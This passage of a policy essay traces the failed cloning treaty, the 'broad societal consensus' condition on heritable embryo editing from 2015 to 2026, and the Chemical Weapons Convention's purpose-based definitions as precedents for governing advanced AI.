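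A narrow treaty, by contrast, would not have obliged anyone to allow research cloning. Costa Rica could have joined it and kept a total ban at home. But its side stood to lose the bargaining power it had from holding back the ban on reproductive cloning, which everybody wanted. Its supporters also saw their integrity at stake. These holdouts acted at least partly out of conviction, so it is hard to see what side payment would have persuaded them.

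### A text that both sides could read their own way

During 2004 the total ban lost support. Angola, Chile and Malawi withdrew as sponsors, and neither side could count on a majority. Several Islamic states said they wanted to learn more about the medical promise of stem cells before deciding. Arsanjani reports that supporters of the narrow ban liked this idea and supporters of the total ban did not, because both expected states to be less inclined to ban the research as they learned more about it. In November Italy proposed a non-binding declaration instead of a treaty.

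The final text called on states to ban the cloning of humans in all its forms "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". "Inasmuch as" can mean "because", which would require states to ban every form, or "to the extent that", which would require them to ban only the incompatible forms. The French and Spanish versions lean towards the second meaning. The text also doesn't define "human life", so a government that thinks life begins with the embryo can read the sentence as a ban on research cloning, while one that thinks it begins later can read it as permission. The Scientist's *UN bans reproductive cloning* reports that one diplomat said the ambiguity was intentional.

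The United Nations' legal committee approved the declaration on human cloning on 18 February 2005 by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions. The UN's *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) records how delegates explained their votes. The United States and Russia both voted in favour but read the text differently. The American delegate took it as a call to prohibit all human cloning, while the Russian delegate hoped that states would leave room for research cloning. Syria, which abstained, and South Korea, which voted against, both said that each state should interpret "human life" for itself.

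Every government wanted to ban reproductive cloning, and one of Belgium's amendments would have called on states to do so outright. It would also have called on them to ban other forms of human cloning to the extent that they were incompatible with human dignity. The committee rejected the amendment by 55 votes to 52. Supporters of a total ban could not accept a sentence that treated the two kinds of cloning differently. As a result, the declaration mentions reproductive cloning only in its preamble, in a reference to UNESCO's 1997 declaration that Belgium succeeded in adding.

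The General Assembly adopted the text on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 states absent. The votes in favour came from 44% of the UN's 191 members at the time. Seven more states later told the UN that they had meant to vote in favour, so some accounts give a higher total.

Governments that voted against the declaration quickly said that it changed nothing for them. Belgium and Sweden said they did not feel bound by it. Britain said it could not in good faith vote for words that others might read as a total ban, and that its research would continue. China, which also opposed reproductive cloning, objected to the vague language. Singapore complained that states wanting to ban medical research had "hijacked" a unanimous concern. Finland regretted that after three years the committee had failed to send even a unanimous political message. Germany's delegate voted in favour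 but said it was not a day to celebrate.

A government's law at home was a poor guide to its vote:

| State | Law at home in 2005 | Vote in the General Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No federal ban on either kind of cloning | For |
| Germany | Both kinds banned | For |
| France | Both kinds banned | Against |
| Canada | Both kinds banned | Against |
| Norway | Both kinds banned | Against |
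| United Kingdom | Reproductive cloning banned, research cloning allowed | Against |

The Bush administration wanted a total ban at home too but lacked the votes in the Senate. Canada disliked the talks' spread into reproductive rights, and Norway saw no merit in a non-binding declaration. France banned research cloning under its own law but would not support wording that others could read as banning it. A negotiator who knew only what each government thought right for its own country would have predicted several of these votes wrongly.

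Sunstein's distinction between particular and abstract agreement fits this case well. In 2001 states agreed on a particular point, that nobody should make a cloned baby, and they could do so for different reasons, such as the health of the child, the nature of the family or the will of God. By 2005 they had replaced that agreement with a phrase about dignity and life, which they agreed on only until someone applied it. Talks on AI could end the same way if states agree about one danger but some refuse to ban it until the others also accept their view on a second, disputed question.

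### UNESCO tries again

In 2008 UNESCO asked its bioethics committee, a group of 36 independent experts, whether the time had come for a binding ban. Adèle Langlois, who sat in on several of the meetings, describes in *The global governance of human cloning* (2017) how a working group recommended a treaty in 2008, withdrew the recommendation in 2009 and made it again in 2010. A parallel committee of government representatives resisted. Germany and Brazil preferred to leave things as they were. One of the experts asked why a treaty was premature in 2010 when it had been timely in 2001.

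In 2011 the working group proposed a ban or moratorium on reproductive cloning that would let each country set its own rules on research cloning. Some experts now doubted that the ethical arguments against reproductive cloning were strong enough, which suggests that the unanimity of 2005 was weaker than delegates had made it sound. Others wanted a vote, but the chair opposed it because the committee had always worked by consensus. He told governments that consensus on a ban would never be possible because the real dispute was about the status of the embryo.

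Langlois blames the procedure more than the subject. She says the chair interpreted consensus so strictly that each member had a veto, whereas bodies that write technical standards require only that every view be considered and that an attempt be made to reconcile conflicting ones. She may be right about the experts, who could only recommend, but it is less clear that a looser rule would have helped at the UN, where governments could vote and repeatedly did. In 2015 the experts again called for a binding ban, and this time the government representatives approved, but nobody started drafting one.

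### National laws and laboratory work

Without a treaty, the rules vary by country. *Variations and voids* (2004), a survey of thirty countries, found no two with identical rules. The World Economic Forum (2017) reported that more than 40 countries formally banned human cloning, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and that the United States and China had no legal prohibition at that time. Langlois found that 23 of the Council of Europe's 47 members had ratified its protocol. She also notes that most national laws refer to the technique used for Dolly and so do not cover newer techniques.

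Regulators can sometimes stop human cloning even in a country with no cloning law. Clonaid ran a laboratory in West Virginia until the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines, stopped it. Clonaid then moved to the Bahamas.

Research cloning progressed slowly where it was legal. In 2004 and 2005 the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo Suk reported making stem cells from cloned human embryos, but by the end of 2005 his results had turned out to be fraudulent. In 2013 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon succeeded in making two lines of stem cells from cloned human embryos, helped by caffeine in the culture medium. The group did the same with cells from adults the next year, and did not try to start a pregnancy. In January 2018 a Chinese group announced the first monkeys cloned from body cells, with six pregnancies and two live births from about 80 cloned embryos.

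The dispute over research cloning, which blocked the treaty, soon lost much of its practical importance. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka found a way to turn ordinary mouse cells back into something like embryonic stem cells, and in 2007 he and James Thomson each did the same with human cells. The method offers patients matched tissue without the use of eggs or embryos. If states had signed a ban on reproductive cloning alone in 2003 and left research cloning for later, they would then have been negotiating over a method that few laboratories needed. Nobody could have known this in 2003, but it is an argument for banning what states already agree on and letting the rest wait.

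### Why nobody has cloned a person

Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve in December 2002, and by 2004 it claimed 14 cloned children. It never allowed independent tests, and hardly anyone believes it. *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning* (Lin, 2026) finds no scientific evidence that anyone has ever cloned a human being. The latest claim came in July 2026, when Bryan Johnson, a wealthy American who hopes to live forever, said he had cloned himself "as a newborn". *Bryan Johnson Says He's Cloned Himself* (Landymore, 2026) explains that some of his cells had actually been turned into stem cells by a method like Yamanaka's.

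The treaty was meant to prevent the birth of cloned humans, and as far as anyone knows none has been born, in countries with a ban or without one. Before 2013, this was because researchers could not get a cloned human embryo to survive even the few days needed to extract stem cells, let alone nine months. When Antinori, Zavos and Clonaid promised cloned babies, nobody knew how to produce them.

The restraint since then is harder to explain. The law accounts for some of it, because a scientist who tried to clone a person in Britain or Germany would risk their career and perhaps prison. But Greely points out that many countries have never banned reproductive cloning, and that the laws have barely changed since the early 2000s, when several people announced cloning projects despite them. The announcements stopped once cloning a human embryo became possible. If law were the main restraint, we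 would expect at least a few attempts in the countries without a ban.

Revulsion has a similar problem. It was strong right after Dolly the sheep was cloned, which is when the would-be cloners were loudest. Cloning has since become more ordinary, and companies now clone pet dogs and polo ponies for customers. Revulsion probably does keep respectable laboratories from trying to clone humans, but it would take only one scientist who doesn't share it to try, and such scientists exist. In 2018, He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of embryos that became babies.

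Poor safety is a better explanation. In a 2001 article, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society as *Don't clone humans*, Rudolf Jaenisch and Ian Wilmut, one of Dolly's creators, warned that at best a few percent of cloned animal embryos survive to birth and that many of the newborns soon die. The monkeys cloned in 2018 fit that estimate. At their rate, one birth would take about 40 cloned embryos, and two out of three pregnancies would fail. A rogue doctor would need many eggs and several women willing to go through this, and would find it hard to keep the attempt secret. Refractor's *30 years since Dolly the sheep* still describes safety as the main barrier in 2026. Langlois found that even most people who defend human cloning in principle agree that trying it now would be wrong.

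Risk alone would not deter everyone, though, if enough people badly wanted a clone. The bioethicist Alta Charo said in the Genetic Literacy Project's *20 years after Dolly the sheep, human cloning is no closer* (2017) that nobody was really researching human cloning any more. A clone is only a younger twin with a different upbringing, so it would not bring back a dead child or extend a billionaire's life. Greely said in Live Science's *Why haven't we cloned a human yet?* that he sees no good reason to clone a human, and that people who dream of improved babies now look to gene editing. In 2020 he was less sure that demand had disappeared, since there were still grieving parents and more egocentric billionaires than ever. He called the lack of attempts a real mystery.

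Patchy laws and ordinary disapproval have probably been enough to stop human cloning because it is dangerous and laborious and gives the customer very little. This gives little reason to think AI developers will hold back without a treaty, because companies and governments expect enormous rewards from more capable AI.

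## Gene editing of embryos and the demand for broad societal consensus

In the cloning talks, states had to agree before they could ban anything. In 2015 a group of scientists proposed the opposite for gene editing, that nobody should use it to make a baby until society agreed. Their proposal is the closest precedent for FLI's call on superintelligence, because both combine a condition about safety with one about public approval.

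Gene editing changes chosen stretches of DNA in a living cell. The best-known tool, CRISPR, uses a short piece of RNA to guide an enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA and cut it. Researchers use the cell's repair of the cut to delete, insert or replace DNA letters. In somatic editing, doctors alter cells such as blood cells, and the patient's children do not inherit the change. In heritable editing, they would alter an egg, a sperm or an embryo and then start a pregnancy. The child would carry the change and could pass it on.

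Thousands of diseases come from a mutation in a single gene, but most couples at risk of passing one on can already create several embryos in a clinic and choose one without the mutation. Heritable editing would mainly help the few who are unlikely to produce a healthy embryo, and people who object to discarding embryos. The editing enzyme may cut in the wrong place, or the edit may take hold in only some of the embryo's cells and leave the child with the disease.

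### The two conditions of 2015

In 2015 researchers in Guangzhou reported using CRISPR on human embryos, which they had chosen because they could not have developed into babies. The American, British and Chinese academies responded with a summit in Washington that December. More than 3,000 scientists from over 50 countries took part, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, but the closing statement gave only the views of the organising committee's 12 members.

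The National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015) said that any clinical use of heritable editing would be irresponsible "unless and until" researchers had resolved the questions of safety and efficacy and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application".

The last three words made the second condition easier to meet than it sounds. Society could approve an edit that prevents a fatal childhood disease and still reject one that makes children taller. It was also fairly clear that, until the conditions were met, laboratories could keep editing embryos for research as long as nobody used them to start a pregnancy. Dean Ball's main complaint about the superintelligence statement is that a ban on building stops anyone from collecting evidence of safety. That complaint has much less force here, because scientists can learn a good deal about an edit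 from an embryo in a dish.

The committee didn't say whether "societal" meant one country or the world. They acknowledged that each nation has authority over what happens on its territory, but added that all nations share the human genome. They asked the academies to set up a forum that would include patients, people with disabilities, faith leaders and industry, but they gave nobody the job of announcing a consensus. They judged that neither condition held at the time, partly because many nations had bans on heritable editing, and this was the closest they came to giving a test for consensus. If bans are the measure, there would be consensus once enough countries had repealed them, but the committee didn't say how many.

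Françoise Baylis, a Canadian philosopher who sat on the committee and became the chief defender of its second condition, admits that both conditions depend on judgement. Someone will have to argue that an edit is safe enough and that society has settled the matter. Drug regulators routinely decide what is safe enough, but no agency has ever certified a society's consensus.

### From agreement to consultation

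Fourteen months later, the US National Academies' *Human Genome Editing* (2017) took a different position. It recommended that regulators permit clinical trials of heritable editing under ten criteria, including the absence of reasonable alternatives, a restriction to serious diseases, and plans to follow the children and their descendants for generations. The report did not require public agreement but called for "broad ongoing participation and input by the public", which a government can provide and still decide against the public's wishes.

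The committee expected disagreement, and wrote that even supporters of the recommendation were unlikely to share the same reasoning. Someone impressed by the benefits could see the ten criteria as good medical practice. A doubter could think them strict enough to prevent the harms she feared. An outright opponent might even accept them because he expected that nobody would ever meet them, particularly the last, which required reliable safeguards against editing for any purpose other than preventing serious disease. This is very close to what Sunstein called an incompletely theorised agreement, and its obvious weakness is that the opponent will feel cheated when a regulator declares the safeguards good enough.

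Baylis (2017), in *Human germline genome editing and broad societal consensus*, called the report an about-face. Most of its authors had not signed the 2015 statement. The long list of people meant to take part in the discussion had shrunk to "the public", which the report never defined. By her account, the 2015 committee had wanted people to discuss which uses of heritable editing were acceptable, if any, whereas the new committee considered treatment permissible and left the public to debate enhancement. Baylis suspected that scientific prestige and a lucrative market contributed to the change. She offered no direct evidence of that, but she was right that the academies had changed the question.

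Heritable editing is unlawful in Britain. In July 2018 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body there, published *Genome editing and human reproduction*, which found no consideration that would rule the technique out altogether. Its working party proposed that an edit should serve the welfare of the future person and should not deepen social division. They opposed any change in the law until there had been "an opportunity for broad and inclusive societal debate". This condition requires even less than public input, because a government can meet it by giving people the opportunity to debate, even if they finish further apart than they started.

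*Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* recounts that the German Ethics Council noticed a related shift in how experts treated risk. Experts had moved from calling heritable editing impermissible as long as the risks were unknown to calling it permissible once the risks were known. Both positions forbid the same things today, but under the second, researchers remove the main objection once they measure the risks accurately, and people who object for other reasons have to make their case from scratch.

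### The consensus that He Jiankui was said to have broken

On 25 November 2018, just before a second summit opened in Hong Kong, news broke that the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui had already edited embryos in an attempt to make children resistant to HIV, and that a woman had given birth to twin girls, known by the pseudonyms Lulu and Nana. Condemnation was swift and nearly unanimous, and many critics accused him of violating an international consensus. In *Human Genome Editing*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Baylis asked which consensus they meant and considered three candidates.

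A rough political consensus against heritable editing did exist. A 2014 survey of 39 countries found that 25 banned it by law and four more banned it in guidelines. The United States blocked it indirectly through a budget clause, and the position of the other nine was ambiguous. A Council of Europe convention that binds 29 countries also forbids it. But China never joined the convention, and other countries' laws do not apply to a researcher in Shenzhen.

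Scientists were more divided. Some wanted a moratorium, while others wanted a route to clinical use, as the American and British reports had recommended. He Jiankui had not met the conditions in either report, so his work offended both camps even though they had not reached a consensus.

Baylis's third candidate was the societal consensus called for in the 2015 statement. Nobody had established a consensus on editing embryos, so He Jiankui could not have violated one, but he had violated the rule that he should wait for one. Feng Zhang, who helped develop CRISPR, quoted that rule against him, as did David Baltimore, the Nobel laureate who chaired both summits. A group of campaigners made the same charge in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Civil society statement to the organizers of the “Second International Summit”* (2018). Baylis took such reactions as a sign that people at least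 agreed that consensus was important.

That is generous, because Baltimore's own committee dropped the rule the same week. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) called He Jiankui's procedure irresponsible and criticized its weak medical justification, poor design, failure to protect the research subjects, and secrecy. It didn't mention the lack of societal consensus. Its criteria for the future included independent oversight, compelling medical need and "attention to societal effects", and the committee expected public acceptability to vary between jurisdictions. The committee still considered clinical trials too risky, but thought it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards them, meaning the steps that take a technique from the laboratory to patients.

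The consensus condition also played no part in He Jiankui's punishment. In 2003 China's health ministry had told fertility clinics not to alter the genes of embryos for reproduction, but had attached no criminal penalty. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted him of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. Since March 2021 China's criminal code has made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison for the gravest cases. Chinese legislators did not need other countries to agree, and a prosecutor applying the new law has to show that someone implanted an edited embryo, which is a question of fact.

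Carolyn Neuhaus, a bioethicist who attended both summits, wrote in the Hastings Center's *Should We Edit the Human Germline?* (2018) that voluntary efforts of this kind have no real enforcement power. Baltimore himself spoke of a failure of self-regulation. A scientist willing to ignore the 2015 statement could do so, and its condition mattered only afterwards, when people used it as one of several standards to condemn him.

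### From the whole world to one nation

In March 2019 Eric Lander, a geneticist who had also sat on the 2015 committee, and 17 colleagues from seven countries tried to restore the condition in a form governments could use. Baylis was among them. They proposed a moratorium in which countries would voluntarily forbid the clinical use of heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. A country could then allow such use if it gave public notice, discussed its plans with other countries for about two years, and established "broad societal consensus in the nation about the appropriateness of the application". Carolyn Riley Chapman, a geneticist working in medical ethics, quotes the phrase in the Hastings Center's *Pursue Public Engagement, but Don’t Expect ‘Broad Societal Consensus’*.

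The words "in the nation" make the condition far easier to meet, because a country that objects can stop only its own scientists. But the 2015 committee had warned that genetic changes would not stay within a single country, since people with edited genes can move abroad and have children there. Countries that objected would still live with some of the results. For embryo editing, this effect is slow and modest. A superintelligence built with the consent of one nation could affect every other nation at once, so requiring only national consent would be much harder to defend.

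Britain had already permitted one kind of heritable genetic change by national decision. Some women carry faults in the DNA of their mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, and pass these faults on to all their children. Doctors can move the nucleus of such a woman's egg into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria. A girl born this way would pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children, so the change is heritable, although nobody edits a gene. After several years of public consultation, the House of Commons approved the technique in February 2015 by 382 votes to 128, and the House of Lords did so by 280 to 48. The regulator approved it in December 2016, and in 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births.

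Three-quarters of the members of the Commons who voted were in favour. If that counts as broad consensus, Britain met the national version of the condition for this one application ten months before the Washington summit set it. Otherwise, Britain decided by ordinary majority rule. Nobody outside Britain had to agree, and Baylis described British scientists as having broken ranks.

The 2019 proposal split the scientists. BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* reports that Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health, backed it strongly. The American academies and Britain's Royal Society instead set up an international commission, which reported in 2020. The African Academy of Sciences' *A Consensus Study Report on Heritable Human Genome Editing* includes the commission's explanation that it would not judge whether any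 country should ever permit clinical use. The commission worked out which uses might come first and what evidence they would need. It wanted extensive societal dialogue in a country before that country decided, but a government can hold such a dialogue without reaching agreement. An expert committee of the World Health Organization, reporting in 2021, concentrated on practical measures such as a research registry and a way for whistleblowers to report rogue clinics.

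The organisers of the third summit, held in London in March 2023, used a different test. The Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023) called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time" and said that, before it could be used, it would at least have to meet reasonable standards of safety and efficacy, be "legally sanctioned", and be developed and tested under rigorous oversight. The statement also noted that societal discussion and policy debate had not "concluded", but it did not ask for them to end in agreement.

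Unlike societal consensus, legal sanction is easy to verify, because anyone can look up whether a legislature has passed a law. It also settles who speaks for society. However, a government can pass a law with a bare majority and very little debate. The summit organisers replaced the consensus condition, which was never met, first with consultation and then with law. Lander's group had narrowed the condition to consensus within a nation, which was probably the most workable version anyone proposed, but neither the commission nor the third summit adopted it.

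### Whether a society can agree about embryos

The organisers had some reason to give up. Chapman argues that people's moral views on embryos will not converge. People who consider an embryo the equal of a person will object to destroying edited embryos that are not implanted, but many scientists and secular ethicists reject the idea that an embryo has that status. Other people fear that editing would lower the standing of people with disabilities. Even those who accept editing for serious diseases disagree about what counts as serious, and Chapman asks whether a raised risk of cancer in adulthood would qualify. She wants governments to hold more discussion, but doubts that it will remove any of these differences.

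Alta Charo, a lawyer who co-chaired the 2017 American committee, asked whether a global consensus would mean a majority, a poll or a vote, and called such a consensus "simply impossible". She also complained that some critics had "weaponized" the phrase to demand an endless moratorium.

Baylis replies that her opponents misunderstand consensus, by which she means neither unanimity nor majority rule. In her 2017 article she described communities in which a person who loses the argument can still be part of the consensus. In the Navajo practice she cites, people talk until everyone agrees or until those opposed no longer think it worthwhile to press their view. Quakers look for the direction in which the group as a whole feels called, and individual members need not fully agree. A women's peace camp of the 1980s counted a decision as consensual if no one felt that the others had misunderstood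 her or denied her a proper hearing.

Diplomatic consensus works in a similar way. But the members of a Quaker meeting know each other and expect to go on meeting, which gives a dissenter reasons to stand aside and the others reasons to listen. It is hard to see what would give such reasons to the 68 million people of Britain, let alone eight billion people. An opponent of abortion who has campaigned for 30 years has already shown that a long discussion will not make her stop pressing her view. Baylis concedes that she has no complete answer to how we would recognise a societal consensus, but she thinks people could work it out with enough time.

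Replying to Chapman, Baylis gave two examples of consensus that societies have already reached. One is the ban on reproductive cloning, which governments supported almost unanimously, though they failed to write it into a treaty. The other is the rule that researchers may grow a human embryo in the laboratory for no more than 14 days.

The cloning example shows that people can agree to forbid something, but it is little evidence of whether they could agree to allow something many of them find troubling. The 14-day rule is better evidence because it did permit research. But people who regard embryos as persons never accepted it. Governments imposed a limit that most of the others could tolerate, and Neuhaus calls this sort of arrangement a compromise. She thinks the real aim of the summits was compromise, and that scientists can agree to follow certain rules in good faith without agreeing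 on their moral basis.

Baylis also says that any consensus will be fragile, because a new event or belief can upset it and force people to negotiate again. The 14-day rule supports her point, since the main international society of stem cell scientists stopped treating the limit as absolute in 2021. This fragility is a problem when consensus is the condition for lifting a ban. If a country's consensus collapsed after the first hundred edited children were born, the country could stop editing embryos, but it could not reverse the changes in those children. Supporters of the superintelligence statement should worry about this even more, because public buy-in that lasted only until the launch would satisfy the statement's wording.

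Other critics object on grounds of justice. Chapman points out that citizens will not have an equal chance to form an opinion or to voice it, and she expects governments, investors, scientists and well-organised groups of rich people to decide how the technology develops. A rule that treats silence as consent would make this worse, because it would count people who had never heard of the discussion as consenting. The process is also expensive. A wealthy country can pay for years of public dialogue, but a poor one may never be able to show that it has met the standard, even if many of its families carry a disease such as sickle cell anaemia. These objections are stronger against holding the discussion badly than against requiring it, since people with little influence would hardly have more if scientists decided among themselves.

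### Planning how before deciding whether

Baylis suspects that scientists' real objection to societal consensus is having to share authority with everyone else. A few weeks after the Hong Kong summit, the presidents of the two American academies and the Chinese academy published an editorial calling for "broad scientific consensus". They wanted society to take part, but the consensus they sought was on the criteria for going ahead. A critic writing for the Hastings Center accused them of handing the decision to scientists who already agreed with them.

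The same complaint follows each of these meetings. Neuhaus wrote that the organisers in Hong Kong called for consensus while treating clinical trials as inevitable, and that public engagement designed to win acceptance of an inevitable technology is really advertising. In 2023 Inf'OGM, a French publication on genetic engineering, reported that members of the coalition Stop Designer Babies were disappointed with the London summit, which they said had barely discussed the values at stake. Some experts who work on public dialogue still ask first whether anyone should use heritable editing at all. *The need to set explicit goals for human germline gene editing* describes a Dutch project, De DNA dialogen, whose organisers continued to put that question to participants.

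In *Heritable human genome editing* (2020), Jackie Leach Scully, who helped write the Nuffield Council's report, agreed with other commentators that nobody can cleanly separate the technical side from the social one, but she still counted it as progress that the 2020 commission had recognised the limits of its expertise. There is also a practical case for planning first, because the 2015 committee wanted society to judge particular applications, and people cannot sensibly judge an application until someone has described what it would do, to whom and at what risk.

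Planning favors going ahead, because it attracts researchers, then investors, and eventually people whose livelihoods depend on approval. They will enter any later debate with more money and better information than their opponents. Anyone who proposes to prepare for superintelligence in detail while the public decides should expect the same thing to happen on a much larger scale.

### The 2025 moratorium call and the companies

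Investors began funding embryo editing in 2025. That May, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT), the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable editing. The three bodies represent researchers, companies and patients involved in gene and cell therapies. In the announcement, ISCT (2025) gave three reasons: too little evidence of safety, too few cases that would require the technique while other therapies are improving, and "the absence of global ethical consensus".

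Ten years after the Washington summit, the demand for consensus had returned as a reason for delay, and the consensus was now to be global. People can check when the moratorium's ten years are up, but it isn't clear what should happen in 2035 if the world still disagrees. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, by two supporters of the moratorium (Smith and Hunt, 2026), argues against heritable editing for "at least" the next ten years and says it should wait for robust ethical, legal and governance arrangements. This makes ten years a minimum, and nobody has the job of declaring that the real condition for ending the moratorium has been met, which was also true of the earlier demand for consensus. The call also has no legal force, as BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out, and serves only as guidance for national legislatures.

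It did not deter the entrepreneur Cathy Tie, who told NPR (2025) in August 2025 about her new company, the first to announce publicly that it planned to work towards gene-edited babies. She said she wanted to do it "in the light", with transparency. According to Undark (2026), reporters had identified three American start-ups with such ambitions by the end of the year: Bootstrap Bio, Preventive, and Tie's company, by then called Manhattan Genomics. In November, the three societies repeated their position in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) and rejected the claim that the technology was ready. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a quarrel between its founders, and Tie started another company, Origin Genomics.

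In June 2026, Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University reported editing human embryos with base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands. Brown (2026), in *New Embryo Editing Technique Takes Us a Step Closer to Designing Babies*, reports that the group called the method "efficient and precise" and said it avoided the chromosome damage and large deletions that CRISPR alone had caused. Chemical & Engineering News was less enthusiastic, reporting in a headline that ISCT listed among its press coverage that base editing in human embryos "fixes some mutations and creates others".

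In September Origin Genomics was testing its own technology on cells in New York. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes the company's aim as proving that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes outweigh the risks. If the company succeeds, it will have met the first condition set in 2015, but Tie has not proposed waiting for the second, which is broad societal consensus.

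Since late 2015, a clause in the US federal budget has forbidden the Food and Drug Administration to spend money on reviewing any trial that involves an embryo with a heritable modification. The agency must treat an application for such a trial as not received, so no trial can lawfully begin. The National Academies objected in 2017 that this also prevented anyone from considering a good proposal and would drive the work to other countries.

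The clause expires with each budget unless Congress renews it. This resembles Wicksell's idea that public spending should lapse unless people renew their consent, and it reverses the burden that the 2015 committee had in mind. Opponents of editing have to win support from Congress each time, while a company only has to wait for the clause to lapse. Some observers told NPR that the Trump administration's support for deregulation and fertility treatment might lead to a change. Tie hopes to avoid the federal rules altogether, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* (2026). She has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws as her legal route. Several states have passed these laws, which give patients access to treatments that federal regulators have not approved.

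There is little support for the claim that the demand for societal consensus held back a useful technology for a decade, or for the claim that it protected children from a dangerous one. Heritable editing has failed the safety condition throughout, and national laws would have blocked most clinics even if the summit had never met, so the consensus condition has never been the only obstacle. It would face its first real test if a company proved an edit safe in a country where the law allowed it but the public was still divided.

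## How states agreed on permitted uses of toxic chemicals

Nearly every government has agreed on the acceptable uses of toxic chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 members, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined. If states can agree about chlorine, which can disinfect drinking water or kill soldiers, a similar agreement about AI is at least conceivable. But the Convention took effect 98 years after states first banned poison gas, and chemists and chemical companies kept working throughout.

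### A century of partial bans

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments promised not to fire projectiles "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases" (quoted in The Week's *Chemical warfare*). In *The World's Red Line* (2013), the political scientist Richard Price explains that delegates wanted some agreements to show for the conference, and found it relatively easy to ban a weapon that no one had yet and that seemed unimportant.

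Germany had the world's most advanced chemical industry, and according to the Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Chemical Weapons*, it was considering chlorine as a weapon as early as 1914. On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium released chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it to the Allied trenches. The declaration covered only projectiles, so Germany could argue that it had kept to the letter of the agreement. Both sides were soon firing gas shells as well. By the end of the war, gas had killed about 90,000 people and injured around a million.

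The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed that loophole by banning the use in war of any poisonous gas, whatever the means of delivery. It did not ban making or storing gas. Many governments, including those of Britain, France and the Soviet Union, joined but reserved the right to use gas against states outside the Protocol and against any enemy that used it first. In practice, they had promised each other only not to use gas first. Italy broke that promise ten years later by using gas in Ethiopia, and the United States didn't join until 1975.

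In the late 1960s, states began serious talks on a full ban of chemical and biological weapons, but they soon split the subject. They banned biological weapons in 1972 and promised to keep negotiating about chemical ones. The chemical ban was harder to agree on and followed 21 years later. In the debate over cloning, opponents of a narrow ban feared that the harder half would never follow.

Inspection was the main obstacle, because a ban on possession is worth little if members can't check each other's factories. The Soviet Union refused to admit foreign inspectors on demand until 1987. Meanwhile, Iraq was gassing Iranian soldiers and its own Kurdish citizens, which showed the superpowers that smaller states could make these weapons too. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy most of their stocks, and in 1991 the United States gave up its claim to keep some for retaliation.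 The Conference on Disarmament finished the text in September 1992. It did so under the same consensus rule it has had during its long deadlock since, so the rule alone cannot explain the deadlock. In January 1993, 130 states signed the Convention in Paris.

The Chemical Weapons Convention was to enter into force 180 days after the 65th state ratified it, but no sooner than two years after it opened for signature. Hungary became the 65th on 31 October 1996, which set the start date at 29 April 1997. No single country could block the Convention by refusing to ratify it. The 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty, by contrast, requires ratification by 44 specific states and is still not in force because several of them have not ratified it.

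The Chemical Weapons Convention could come into force once 65 states had ratified it, even if none of them had chemical weapons. It nearly did so without either of the two states with the largest stockpiles. Russia, which had the largest, ratified about six months after the treaty came into force. The United States had the second largest, and its Senate approved the treaty only five days before it took effect, by 74 votes to 26. American chemical companies had lobbied for the treaty, partly because members would soon have to stop trading some chemicals with non-members. The fixed start date, which the Senate could not postpone, probably helped them.

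### Defining a weapon by its purpose

The Hague declaration failed partly because it banned a particular device. The Convention instead defines a chemical weapon by its intended use. Under Article II, any toxic chemical, or any precursor used to make one, is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the Convention, publishes the article in full.

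The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against toxic chemicals. Armed forces may use toxic substances, such as some rocket fuels, in ways that don't depend on their toxicity. Governments may use toxic chemicals for law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that the Convention's ban on toxic chemicals, unless they are intended for permitted purposes, also covers chemicals that nobody has listed. A new nerve agent invented for an army is therefore banned too. In 2018, attackers poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a family of Soviet nerve agents. Members then added Novichoks to the Convention's lists, although making them as weapons was already illegal.

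Manufacturers use thiodiglycol in inks and textile dyeing, but it is also a direct precursor of mustard gas, and Iraq bought hundreds of tonnes of it from Western companies in the 1980s. Suppose an ink company buys 15 tonnes in a year. Because thiodiglycol is a precursor, the company needs a permitted purpose for buying it. Making ink is one, and 15 tonnes is a reasonable quantity if the company sells enough ink to account for it. If the company is a front for an army that wants mustard gas, the same 15 tonnes are a chemical weapon even before anyone has made any gas. If the company makes ink but needs only two tonnes a year, it will have to explain the other 13.

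Officials cannot directly observe what a chemical is intended for, so the Convention also has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals to monitor. Thiodiglycol is on Schedule 2. A government must declare any plant that makes, processes or consumes more than one tonne of it a year, and international inspectors may visit plants that exceed ten tonnes. The ink company exceeds both limits, so inspectors could compare its purchases with its output.

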